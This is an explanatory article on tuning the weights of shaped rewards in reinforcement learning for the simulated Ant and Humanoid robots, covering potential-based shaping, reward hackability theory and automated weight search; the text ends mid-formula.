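# Tuning the weights of a shaped reward against an external task score in reinforcement learning

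## Shaped rewards, external scores and the weights in Ant and Humanoid

Reinforcement learning is a form of machine learning in which a program, the agent, tries actions, receives a number called the reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more total reward. In robotics the designer writes the reward by hand. It usually adds up several terms, such as forward speed, staying upright and economy of effort, each multiplied by a reward weight. This weighted sum is the shaped reward. The designer often wants something simpler from the robot, such as walking far, landing quickly or leaving the table clean. The external score measures how well the finished behaviour meets that goal, and it is not used in training.

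The weights set how much each term of the shaped reward counts. With different weights, the same robot trained with the same learning algorithm can end up running, shuffling or standing still, and a high total shaped reward does not by itself mean a high external score. Tuning the weights means changing them, training again and checking the external score. Two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Humanoid, are common test cases, partly because their rewards have few terms and their goal, covering ground, is easy to measure.

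### Policies, returns and two learning algorithms

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes; in current practice it is a neural network. The agent acts in episodes, runs of limited length that start from roughly the same position. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most algorithms maximise a discounted version of it, in which a reward *t* steps ahead counts only γ to the power *t*, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1:

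$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

Here π is the policy, *r* the reward at each step and *T* the length of the episode. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues, 2024) lists 0.97 as the baseline discount factor for one of its Humanoid set-ups. At that value, a reward 100 steps away in a 1,000-step episode counts for about 5% of an immediate one. The distance a robot covers counts every metre equally, so the quantity the algorithm maximises differs from the external score even before anyone adjusts the weights.

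Most of the experiments on Ant and Humanoid use Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) or Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). PPO is on-policy, which means it collects a batch of experience with the current policy, improves the policy on that batch, and then collects a fresh one. SAC is off-policy, which means it stores past experience in a replay buffer and keeps learning from it. SAC therefore needs far fewer simulated steps, as Freeman, Frey and colleagues (2021) found in *Brax* when they implemented both algorithms for their physics simulator. SAC also adds a bonus for randomness in the policy's actions, and the size of the reward relative to that bonus affects how much the agent explores.

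### Why designers do not train on the external score

*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) gives two reasons why distance tends to work badly as a reward, even when the task is scored by distance. The agent has to find an improvement by chance before it can learn from it, which can take a prohibitively long time when it has many joints. A robot can also cover ground in ways that nobody wants, such as running with flailing arms or rolling along the floor.

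The first problem is worst when the score is sparse, recording only success or failure. Faust and colleagues illustrate it with a third robot task, Humanoid Standup, where the robot must get up from the ground. Full success would be a height of about 1.4 metres. Few of the 1,000 trained policies reached it, and many levelled off at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, where they had probably learned to sit up or rise to one knee. A pass-or-fail score rates all of these the same as lying flat, so Faust and colleagues used a graded measure, the height reached, even for the outer comparison between policies.

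A score can also come too late. In Humanoid, the agent sets 17 joint torques at each step, or 17,000 over a full episode of 1,000 steps, and a single score at the end wouldn't show which of them helped.

Neither objection applies fully to Ant and Humanoid. Distance is the sum of the ground covered at each step, so a designer could reward progress alone and drop the other terms. Faust and colleagues didn't test that option. Their experiments compared reweighted versions of the standard reward with the standard reward, and their case against using distance alone rests on earlier work and general experience. For these two robots, that case depends mostly on the second reason, along with the fact that an untrained robot falls over almost at once and has little forward motion to learn from.

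In practice, designers start from a simple reward, train a policy, and watch the result. Then they change a weight or add a term for energy or posture, and train again. Dierkes and colleagues describe the automated form of this process as two nested loops. The inner loop trains a policy on given weights. The outer loop scores the policy on the task, and a search algorithm uses that score to choose the next weights. Because the external score is used only in the outer loop, it can be as sparse as a single number per episode while the agent still gets feedback from the shaped reward during training.

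### The two robots and their episodes

Ant and Humanoid are benchmark tasks that run on MuJoCo, a physics engine, and the Farama Foundation now maintains them in its Gymnasium library. According to the foundation's *Ant* documentation, the robot has a torso and four legs with two segments each, stands 75 centimetres tall and weighs 911 grams. The policy sets the torque at each of its eight hinges. According to the *Humanoid* documentation, the robot has a torso, two arms and two legs, and the goal is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over.

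An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, which is 50 seconds of simulated time in Ant (0.05 seconds per step) and 15 seconds in Humanoid (0.015 seconds per step). The simulator ends the episode early if the height of the torso leaves a set range, 0.2 to 1.0 metres for Ant and 1.0 to 2.0 metres for Humanoid. This usually happens because of a fall, though a high enough leap would also end the episode. The penalty for a fall is the loss of all later reward. The height rule also shapes behaviour in ways that people usually credit to the reward terms. For example, it would end the episode within a few steps if a Humanoid rolled along the floor. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, count both the termination rule and the survival bonus among the design choices behind reinforcement learning's reputation for brittle results.

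Brax, the simulator by Freeman and colleagues, has its own reconstructions of Ant and Humanoid, which are similar but not identical to the MuJoCo originals. The number of torques is the same, but the 2021 Brax Humanoid gives the policy 299 observed values, while Gymnasium's current Humanoid gives it 348.

### The shaped reward and its default weights

For both robots in Brax, Dierkes and colleagues write the shaped reward at each step as

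$$\tilde{r} = \alpha\,\left(w_{\text{dist}}\, r_{\text{dist}} + w_{\text{healthy}}\, r_{\text{healthy}} - w_{\text{force}}\, r_{\text{force}}\right)$$

The distance term rewards forward progress. The healthy term is the survival bonus, a constant added at every step on which the robot has not fallen. The force term is a control cost that grows with the forces on the joints. The factor α is the reward scale, which multiplies every term and so doesn't change the ratios between them.

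| Term | Ant, default weight | Humanoid, default weight |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1 | 1.25 |
| Healthy (survival bonus) | 1 | 5 |
| Force (control cost) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Contact cost (Gymnasium v5 only) | 0.0005 | 0.0000005 |

The weights are hard to interpret without knowing the units. Gymnasium defines the forward reward as displacement divided by the duration of the step, which gives speed in metres per second, and the Brax figures are consistent with this definition. One tuned Humanoid policy in Dierkes and colleagues has a "distance" of 6,068 over an episode. If this is a sum of speeds, the average is about 6 metres per second, a fast run, whereas a distance in metres would require the robot to move six metres per step. Summed speed and distance differ only by a constant factor for robots with the same step duration, so both rank policies in the same order.

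The progress reward equals the bonus for staying upright at a speed of 1 metre per second in Ant and 4 metres per second in Humanoid. A Humanoid that falls at step 200 misses 4,000 points of that bonus. Such a large bonus keeps an unsteady two-legged robot on its feet early in training, but it also makes the reward for standing still fairly high.

These weights don't carry over to other robots. The worked examples in *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the Farama Foundation's announcement of the latest version, load other four-legged robots into the Ant task and lower the control-cost weight from 0.5 to 0.05 for one and to 0.001 for another. The announcement advises starting with a control cost of zero and raising it as needed, which is tuning the weight by hand.

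### Different rewards under the same name

Gymnasium's reward has a fourth term that the Brax formula lacks, a contact cost for large external forces on the body. In version 3 and earlier, contact forces were stuck at zero under some releases of the software that links Python to MuJoCo. In version 4, a bug kept the cost at zero in Humanoid, and Ant applied it only if the user switched it on. Version 5 includes the cost by default in both tasks. It has little effect on Ant's total reward because the simulator clips the 78 force values to between −1 and 1 before squaring them, which limits the cost to about 0.04 per step, or 39 points in a full episode.

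Version 5 also corrects the survival bonus. Earlier versions gave it on every step, but version 5 gives it only on steps where the robot is healthy. Since the episode normally ends at the first unhealthy step, the old rule added one extra bonus per fall, worth 5 points in Humanoid. Early in training, the robot falls in every episode, so it received the extra bonus each time. The Farama Foundation reports faster learning after the fix.

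These changes limit which published results can be compared. The Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo* overview treats versions 2 and 3 as equivalent under default settings. Most tasks remain comparable in version 4, but Ant and the Humanoid tasks do not, and their results change again in version 5. The differences are larger in other simulators. *Isaac Gym* (2021) describes a simulator that runs on graphics processors and also has robots called Ant and Humanoid, but their reward has eight terms, including one for heading towards a target and a separate penalty for falling. A return of 6,000 on Ant is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the simulator and the version.

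### Own shaped return, default shaped return and external score

Once the weights themselves change, "the return" becomes ambiguous, and much confusion about reward tuning starts here.

A policy's own shaped return is its total reward under the weights it was trained with. Its default shaped return is its total reward under the benchmark's published weights, regardless of which weights it was trained with. The external score measures performance on the task, here distance, and doesn't use the weights. The two returns are equal for a policy trained with the default weights, which is probably why many papers don't distinguish them.

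The own shaped return is useless for comparing different weights, as a simple case shows. Take a Humanoid that stays up for all 1,000 steps at an average of 2 metres per second, with force terms that add up to 1,000. Its return under the default weights, and then under weights twice as large, is

1.25 × 2,000 + 5 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 7,400  
2.5 × 2,000 + 10 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 1,000 = 14,800

Raising the weights can increase the shaped return without changing the policy or moving the robot any farther. An outer loop that chose weights by the shaped return they produce would therefore raise them all.

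The figures differ widely for the tuned Humanoid policy mentioned above, which was trained with PPO under weights of 9.28 for distance, 2.82 for health and 0.938 for force. Dierkes and colleagues report an external score of 6,068 and a default shaped return of 12,440. They do not report its shaped return under its own weights, but this would be roughly 58,000 if the printed weights are correct and the robot stayed upright throughout. Almost all of the gap between the two returns comes from the heavier distance weight, and the gap does not measure the quality of the gait.

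Doubling every weight can change what an agent learns, even though it leaves the ranking of policies by return unchanged. SAC adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, and a larger reward makes that bonus relatively smaller, which weakens the incentive to explore. Dierkes and colleagues therefore tuned the reward scale α separately for SAC on these robots, and in their best configurations α was about 7.4 for both.

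Scoring every policy with the default shaped return allows comparison across weights, but only within one version of one simulator. In *Inconsistency in solved return for Humanoid environment*, LabChameleon, a Brax user, asked the developers which return counts as solving the task, because the original paper suggested about 12,000 and the tutorial 13,000. The developers replied that they had no particular number, and that setting one would require a new analysis for the current version and for each physics backend. The default return is also still a shaped reward, so it reflects whatever balance between speed, survival and effort the benchmark's designers chose.

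### Goodhart's law and drift

Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal, tends to stop tracking that goal once somebody optimises it hard. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s. The proxy and the goal may agree well in the cases people looked at when they chose the proxy, but optimisation searches for new cases and favours those where the proxy is high, even for reasons unrelated to the goal. The law is a rule of thumb that doesn't predict when a proxy will fail or how badly, and some proxies continue to track their goals well.

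In reward tuning, the shaped return is the proxy and the external score stands for the goal. Drift means that the shaped return rises while the external score stalls or falls. The weights must stay fixed when measuring drift, because a rise that comes from larger weights is only a change of units. One can either follow a run's own shaped return through training or compare several policies on the default shaped return.

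Suppose a Humanoid runs at 4 metres per second and falls after 500 steps, then with further training slows to 1 metre per second and stays up for all 1,000. Ignoring the force term, its return under the default weights rises from 5,000 to 6,250, while its summed speed drops from 2,000 to 1,000. Under Ant's default weights, the same change would lower the return from 2,500 to 2,000, so the return would fall along with the distance travelled.

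## When a higher shaped return guarantees a higher external score

The same change in behaviour can thus raise the return under one set of weights and lower it under another, even though it reduces the distance in both cases. To work out when the two scores must agree, it helps to separate a policy's behaviour from the weights used to score it.

### A policy as a list of totals

Over an episode, a Humanoid policy builds up three totals: its summed forward speed, which the benchmark reports as distance, the number of steps it stays upright, and its summed force cost. Call them *D*, *U* and *F*, averaged over many episodes, and put them in a vector f(π) = (*D*, *U*, *F*). The shaped return is then

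$$J_w(\pi) = w_{\text{dist}}\,D + w_{\text{healthy}}\,U - w_{\text{force}}\,F = w \cdot f(\pi)$$

where *w* is the vector of weights, with a minus sign on the force weight. This is a dot product: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. Training changes f, and tuning changes *w*. The external score is a dot product too, with the weights (1, 0, 0). Mannion, Devlin and Mason (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, work with the same picture, in which the agent receives a reward vector with one component per objective.

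In an invented Humanoid example, one policy, the stander, never moves and never falls. The other, the walker, moves briskly, covers about 9 metres (a summed speed of 600) and falls after 200 timesteps.

| Policy | Distance | Upright steps | Force | Return under default weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stander | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Walker | 600 | 200 | 500 | 1,700 |

The default weights put the stander far ahead, though it scores zero on the task. Now leave the survival weight open and call it *h*. The stander earns 1,000*h*. The walker earns 750 for distance, loses 50 for force and collects 200*h* for staying up, so it wins only if

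700 + 200*h* > 1,000*h*, that is, if *h* < 0.875.

The designer could instead keep the survival weight at 5 and raise the distance weight above 6.75. Removing the control cost would not be enough, because it would give the walker only another 50 points.

The ranking of any two policies depends on *w* and the difference between their vectors, which is (600, −800, 500) for the walker minus the stander. The walker ranks higher when the dot product of *w* with this difference is positive. The weights that produce a tie form a plane through the origin, and the order reverses when the weights cross that plane. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never moves them across it, so the reward scale does not affect the ranking. Each pair of policies has its own plane, so a change in the weights that corrects the order of one pair can reverse the correct order of another.

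Ranking some pairs of policies doesn't require tuning the weights. If one policy goes farther than the other, stays up at least as long and uses no more force, it ranks higher under any weights that reward distance and don't penalise survival or reward force.

The totals in the table are undiscounted, and discounting alone can reverse their order. With a discount factor of 0.97, the walker collects 99.8% of the stander's discounted survival bonus in its 200 steps. If the walker earns at an even rate until it falls, and the first step counts in full, its discounted return from the start is about 283, against 167 for the stander, with the default weights unchanged. The lost bonus still has a large effect on returns measured from the steps just before the fall. A shaped return and an external score can therefore be compared cleanly only if both use the same discount.

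The three totals are themselves summaries of a longer list. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe a policy by how often it visits each combination of state and action, with later visits discounted:

$$F^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, P(S_t = s, A_t = a)$$

This vector is the policy's occupancy measure, with one entry for each state-action pair. A reward function also assigns a number to each pair, so the expected return is again a dot product. The same reasoning therefore applies to every reward that depends only on the current state and action, including rewards that haven't been split into terms. Skalse and colleagues assume finite numbers of states and actions. Humanoid's joint angles and torques are continuous, so the sum would become an integral there.

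### Potential-based shaping

There is one kind of extra term whose weight cannot reverse any pair. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state. The potential might be the height of the torso, or minus the distance to a goal. At each step, the designer adds the discounted change in potential to the reward:

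$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over an episode of *T* steps, counted from zero, the added rewards sum to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})] = \gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes and only the first and last terms remain. The starting potential Φ(s₀) doesn't depend on the policy. If the final term vanishes or is the same for every policy, shaping adds the same constant to every policy's return, so their order doesn't change.

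In a task that never ends, the final term, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinks to zero as long as the potential is bounded, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. In an episode of finite length, the term depends on where the episode ends and can change which policy is best, as Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*. The standard remedy, from a 2017 analysis by Marek Grześ, is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) extend the rule to episodes that a time limit cuts off, so for Humanoid the potential must be zero at step 1,000 as well as at a fall.

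Humanoid's distance term shows how much the final term can matter. It rewards the change in the robot's forward position, so without discounting it also telescopes, leaving the final position minus the starting one, which is the external score. If a designer treated position as a potential and set that potential to zero at the end of the episode, the last step would cancel all the reward the robot had accumulated by walking.

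The survival bonus also fails the terminal condition. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant to every reward is the same as using a constant potential, except on the step into a terminal state. To give 5 points per upright step in potential-based form at a discount factor of 0.97, the potential must be −5/0.03, or about −167, in every upright state and zero after a fall. The step on which the robot falls would then add 167 points, the discounted value of all the bonuses it is about to miss. This would offset the lost bonuses, so the term would no longer discourage falling. An ordinary survival bonus discourages falling because it changes the order of policies.

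Ng and colleagues guarantee that the optimal policies are the same with the added term as without it. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, add that the identity behind this result holds for every policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. A potential multiplied by a weight is still a potential, so in theory the designer can give such a term any weight. But the term preserves only the ranking of policies under the base reward. If the base reward is distance, a higher shaped return from the same start means a greater discounted distance. If the base reward is Humanoid's default sum, the stander still outscores the walker by 3,300 undiscounted points.

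Klassen also shows how an ordinary bonus goes wrong. On a short chain of states, each move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. One step forward and one step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the agent can keep gaining points by repeating them. With a potential that rises by 3 per state towards the goal, the step back loses an extra 3 points, and the pair earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as with no shaping. The example simplifies a failure from 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The bicycle learned to circle its starting point.

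Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward that isn't of the potential form can make a worse policy optimal, except for multiplying the whole reward by a positive number and adding a constant. A designer who knows a lot about the robot may still be able to use other terms safely, but has to justify each one.

The potential can change during training. *Dynamic potential-based reward shaping*, a 2012 paper by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko, showed that the sum still telescopes if each step subtracts the old state's potential as it was when the agent left that state and adds the new state's potential as it was when the agent reached it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving a learned potential while the agent trains. Bahrpeyma warns that the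 proof doesn't automatically cover rewards recomputed later for stored experience, which matters for off-policy algorithms such as SAC.

### Learning speed and unfinished training

The theorem compares finished policies. It does not guarantee that the agent will learn faster or reach a better policy by the time training stops.

In theory the best potential is the optimal value function, which gives the return an ideal policy would collect from each state. With that potential, in a deterministic environment, every optimal action earns a shaped reward of zero and every other action earns less. Müller and Kudenko tested it on a 25-by-25 grid that the agent had to cross from corner to opposite corner. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the future return, or Q-value, of each action in each state. It converged quickly when the Q-values started at zero, but failed to converge within 100,000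 steps when they started at 1 or −1, even though the shaped reward already distinguished optimal actions from the others.

A 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora explains this sensitivity. For Q-learning with a table of values, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the agent's initial estimates. Shaping can therefore help the agent early in learning or steer it toward poor actions. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the exact equivalence holds for neural networks, where an update for one state also changes the estimates for others.

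Müller and Kudenko found a similar sensitivity with a neural network on two small control tasks. They shifted the potential by a constant in all non-terminal states, which in theory doesn't change how policies rank. On Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, agents learned faster than without shaping when the shift lowered the per-step reward or left it unchanged. When the shift raised it, their performance stayed close to zero. On Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, agents solved the task reliably with only two of the tested shifts. The optimal policies were the same under every shift, but many agents didn't learn one in the training they had.

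The discount factor can also make the shaped reward negative for a small improvement. When the potential is positive, this happens if the improvement is less than (1 − γ)/γ times the current potential. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 1, the threshold is about 0.01. A robot controller that acts 100 times a second makes many improvements smaller than that, and each would earn a negative shaped reward.

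The terminal condition can also remove guidance that the agent needs. Cipollone and colleagues consider a task that gives a reward only for reaching a goal. With zero potential at the end, every episode that misses the goal has the same total return, however close the agent came. They kept a nonzero final potential so that exploration would continue to favor promising states. This required a second learner, trained on the original reward, to recover the optimal policy.

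### The humanoid benchmark

Most early tests of potential-based shaping used grids or other small problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test on a simulated MIT Humanoid, which has 18 joints. They fixed the arms and let the policy control the ten leg joints. The robot had to follow commands for speed and turning rate, whereas the benchmark Humanoid only has to run forward.

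Jeon and colleagues first tuned and then froze the weights of a baseline reward with eight terms. Two terms rewarded following the commands, and the others penalised things such as jerky actions, high torques and early termination. They then added three common shaping terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres, and symmetrical legs that don't twist. They used each shaping term in two forms. The direct form rewards the posture at every step, and the potential-based form rewards only a change in posture. After tuning the weights of both forms, they trained ten policies with the baseline alone, ten with direct shaping added, and ten with potential-based shaping added. They compared the policies only on total baseline reward, so larger shaping weights couldn't inflate the score.

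All three conditions reached similar performance within 1,000 rounds of PPO, though potential-based shaping finished slightly higher and reached that level slightly sooner. The conditions differed more clearly in consistency, with a variance between the ten runs of 0.946 for potential-based shaping, 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline alone.

Direct shaping ended slightly below the baseline on the baseline reward. That ranking is a little misleading, because the policies trained on the baseline reward alone turned the robot's legs inward and often ended the episode early in fast turns. Both forms of shaping corrected the legs. Direct shaping also kept the average body height at 0.596 metres, closer to the designer's guess of 0.60 metres than the 0.639 metres under potential-based shaping. There is no reason to think 0.60 metres was the best height for running.

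Jeon and colleagues then varied the weight of one shaping term at a time, from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times it. With direct shaping, a large weight made the policy satisfy the posture term but lose baseline reward. The upright-torso term hurt performance most, since a running body naturally leans and sways. With potential-based shaping, performance changed far less across the whole range, which is close to what the theorem predicts for a policy that has finished learning. A designer using potential-based shaping can therefore get the weight badly wrong without much harm.

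There is a complication, because the benchmark didn't use the exact potential-based form. Discounting inside the shaping term made training unstable, so Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 there while PPO kept its discount factor of 0.99. They acknowledge that this technically gives up the guarantee. One line of algebra shows by how much:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = [\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

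The first part is true potential-based shaping, and the second is direct shaping at 1% of the weight. The potential-based version of the upright-torso term had a tuned weight of 1, so even at ten times that weight, the direct part had a weight of only 0.1, compared with 5 in the tuned direct version. This departure from the theorem was small, which probably helps explain why the results still agreed with it.

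The benchmark covers one robot and three posture terms, and the eight baseline weights still needed hand tuning. Potential-based shaping made the added terms easier to weight, but it did not determine how to balance speed, effort and safety within the baseline.

### Unhackable pairs of rewards

Potential-based terms preserve the order of policies exactly. A designer might settle for a shaped reward that sometimes ranks two policies as equal when they differ in distance, but never ranks the worse one higher. Skalse and colleagues asked when such a reward exists.

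They call two rewards hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if there are two policies π and π′ in the set such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. The stander and the walker are such a pair, so Humanoid's default reward and distance are hackable, at least on undiscounted totals. Two rewards can still be unhackable if one gives two policies the same return and the other gives them different returns. A trivial reward, which gives every policy the same return, is therefore unhackable with respect to any other reward, but it is useless for training.

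"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" illustrates this with a household robot that can clean any selection of three rooms, with a reward for each. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom equally but ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, while the owner prefers the reverse. Equal weights on all three rooms can also fail. They are unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, they rank cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 to the owner, above cleaning the kitchen alone.

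This robot has only eight policies, since it either cleans each room or doesn't. Over these eight, two nontrivial rewards can be unhackable without ranking all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is impossible over the set of all stochastic policies, which can choose actions at random with any probabilities.

Suppose two rewards never rank two policies in opposite orders, and take one policy that is best under both and one that is worst under both. An agent with memory could toss a weighted coin at the start of the episode to decide which of them to follow, and changing the weight would let it reach any expected score in between. Now suppose another policy has the same shaped return as a coin with a 60% chance of choosing the best policy, but the same external score as a coin with only a 40% chance. A fair coin would then beat that policy on external score and lose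 to it on shaped return, which contradicts the assumption. So each policy must match the same coin under both rewards, and the two rankings are identical.

Ordinary policies depend only on the current state, so they can't act on an earlier coin toss, and the full proof uses the geometry of occupancy measures. A simplified version is a plot with distance on the horizontal axis, upright steps on the vertical axis, and one gait marked as a point. Policies with the same distance as that gait lie on a vertical line through the point. Ignoring force, policies with the same default return lie on a sloping line through it, along which one upright step is worth four units of distance. The scores disagree in two wedges between these lines. For example, a policy that covers 100 fewer units of distance but has 26 more upright steps lies in one of the wedges, because its return is 5 points higher.

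Skalse and colleagues show that if a policy gives every action some probability, small changes to those probabilities can move its occupancy measure in every direction open to it. Returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so the points with the same return as this policy form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space. If no small change raises the shaped return while lowering the external score, the hyperplanes for the two returns must coincide. Because returns are linear, the hyperplanes then coincide at every other policy too, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

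The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, because it covers any set that contains a policy together with all sufficiently small variations on it. Such sets include the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the optimum, however narrow, and the set of all nearly deterministic policies that keep a little randomness for exploration.

Finite sets of policies are the exception. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any reward and any finite set containing at least two policies with different occupancy measures, there is a second reward that is non-trivial, not equivalent to the first, and unhackable with it. The proof gradually turns the reward vector until it points in the opposite direction, along a path that avoids trivial rewards. Two policies must tie before they can swap places, so at the first tie the reward no longer distinguishes between a pair that the original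 ranked differently, but it hasn't reversed the order of any pair.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. Two reward functions count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, though training may never come near those policies. The definition also counts harmless cases, such as an elaborate behaviour with a high true score and a low proxy score that no training run would find. They suggest ignoring differences below some threshold, or weighting each disagreement by how likely training is to encounter it, but leave that to future work. Whether a particular run goes wrong depends on the path it takes, and the angle between the two reward vectors helps determine how soon it should stop.

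### What a designer can do with weights alone

By the theorem, two rewards rank all stochastic policies identically only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a term that adds the same amount to every policy's return. Potential-based terms meet this condition, but the survival bonus and control cost in Ant and Humanoid do not, because policies differ in how long they stay up and how much force they use. A higher shaped return therefore guarantees greater distance only if the designer sets both weights to zero, which also removes the help these terms were meant to give the agent.

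By changing the weights, the designer can choose which pairs of policies the return ranks in the wrong order. Under the default Humanoid weights, the policy that goes farther also has the higher return if its lead in distance exceeds the sum of four times the number of upright steps it gives up and 0.08 times the extra force it uses. The walker needed a lead of 3,240 but had only 600. Lowering the survival weight to 0.5 reduces the required lead to 360, which gives the walker the higher return, but it also weakens the incentive to stay upright early in training.

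The designer can also narrow the set of policies. Robots that never fall all get the same survival bonus, so it doesn't affect which of them has the higher shaped return. Among these robots, the shaped return and the external score can disagree only if the faster robot uses more than 12.5 extra units of force for each extra unit of distance. This is consistent with the theorem, because a small change to a policy's action probabilities can make the robot fall, which removes the policy from the set.

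The exception for finite sets is of limited practical use. The theorem guarantees that a suitable reward function exists, but not that three weights can express it. A designer who has trained 20 policies can check whether the default shaped return ranks them by distance, and may well find that it does. But the next training run can produce a policy that breaks the agreement, so the designer has to measure that policy's distance as well.

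## How reward weights are searched against an external score

The distance a designer measures for each new policy can also guide the choice of the next weights. Adjusting the weights by hand takes patience and a lot of guesswork, so several research groups have used a search algorithm instead.

### The two-level problem

Dierkes and colleagues give the two nested loops a formal definition. Let *A* stand for a complete training run with hyperparameters θ, which are settings of the learning algorithm such as its learning rate. Given reward weights *w*, the run returns a policy. The outer loop looks for the weights whose policy has the best external score:

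$$\pi = A_\theta(w), \qquad \mathcal{O}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[o(\tau)\right], \qquad w^* \in \arg\max_{w\in W}\ \mathcal{O}\left(A_\theta(w)\right)$$

Here τ is one episode, *o*(τ) is the external score of that episode, and *W* is the range of weights the designer allows.

The external score is not used in the inner loop, so it needs no gradient, and a person could measure it with a stopwatch. But each run gives the search little information, because a Humanoid agent may collect millions of rewards while it trains and the outer loop gets only one number. In Ant and Humanoid, the shaped reward and the external score overlap, because the distance term rewards the agent for the same progress that the external score adds up. The outer loop sets how much that progress counts relative to the other terms.

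*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of automated reward-design methods, traces this formulation to a 2009 paper by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto. They distinguished between the reward an agent learns from and the "fitness" by which its designer judges it. Each reward they considered assigned values to states such as being hungry or thirsty. They trained a simple agent under every reward in a coarse grid and kept the reward whose agent achieved the highest fitness.

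The outer loop scores only the policy that training returns, so a shaped reward doesn't have to rank every pair of policies correctly, and most don't. Even if a motionless robot would earn the most shaped reward, the weights can still get the best task score as long as the agent never settles into standing still. Weights that favor a fast runner are useless if the agent doesn't find that policy in the time available.

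Evaluating one set of weights takes at least one training run, and repeating the run with a different random seed gives a different score. Trying every combination of ten values for each of Humanoid's three weights would take 1,000 runs. Wipe, a task in which a simulated robot arm cleans a table, has seven tunable weights and would take ten million runs.

### Gaussian-process bandits

Faust and colleagues treated the outer loop as a problem of choosing experiments. Their 2019 system, AutoRL, trained up to 1,000 agents per search on 100 parallel workers, and Google's tuning service Vizier chose the weights. The procedure has five steps:

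1. Draw random weights for the first 100 agents and train them.
2. When an agent finishes, run its policy for 50 episodes and average the external score.
3. Add the weights and the score to a shared record, and fit a Gaussian process to it.
4. Use the fitted model to choose weights for a new agent, and train it on the free worker.
5. Stop after 1,000 agents and return the policy with the best score.

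A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a predicted score μ(*w*) and an uncertainty σ(*w*) for any weights, including untried ones. The uncertainty is small near weights that the search has already tested and grows farther away. In its usual form, the bandit rule picks the weights that maximise

$$\mu(w) + \kappa\,\sigma(w)$$

where κ sets how strongly the search favours unexplored regions. Faust and colleagues call their method evolutionary, though it doesn't breed new weights from old ones.

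With 100 workers, a search takes about ten times as long as one ordinary training run. The model chooses each new set of weights from incomplete results, because up to 99 other agents are still training. PPO trained each Humanoid agent for about 158 million steps, so a full search of 1,000 agents would simulate about 158 billion steps, or roughly 75 years of robot time.

AutoRL searched the reward weights and left the hyperparameters at their defaults. For comparison, Faust and colleagues also used Vizier to tune the hyperparameters with the default reward. Under the same training budget, the reward search produced more high-scoring policies, with its largest lead on Humanoid. Neither search could adjust weights and hyperparameters together.

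### Differential evolution with short training runs

Few groups have the compute for a thousand full training runs. Dierkes and colleagues used DEHB, an algorithm that gives most candidates only a short training run. It combines two older methods, differential evolution and HyperBand.

Differential evolution keeps a population of configurations, each a list of numbers. To make a new candidate, it takes three members *a*, *b* and *c* and computes

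$$v = a + F\,(b - c)$$

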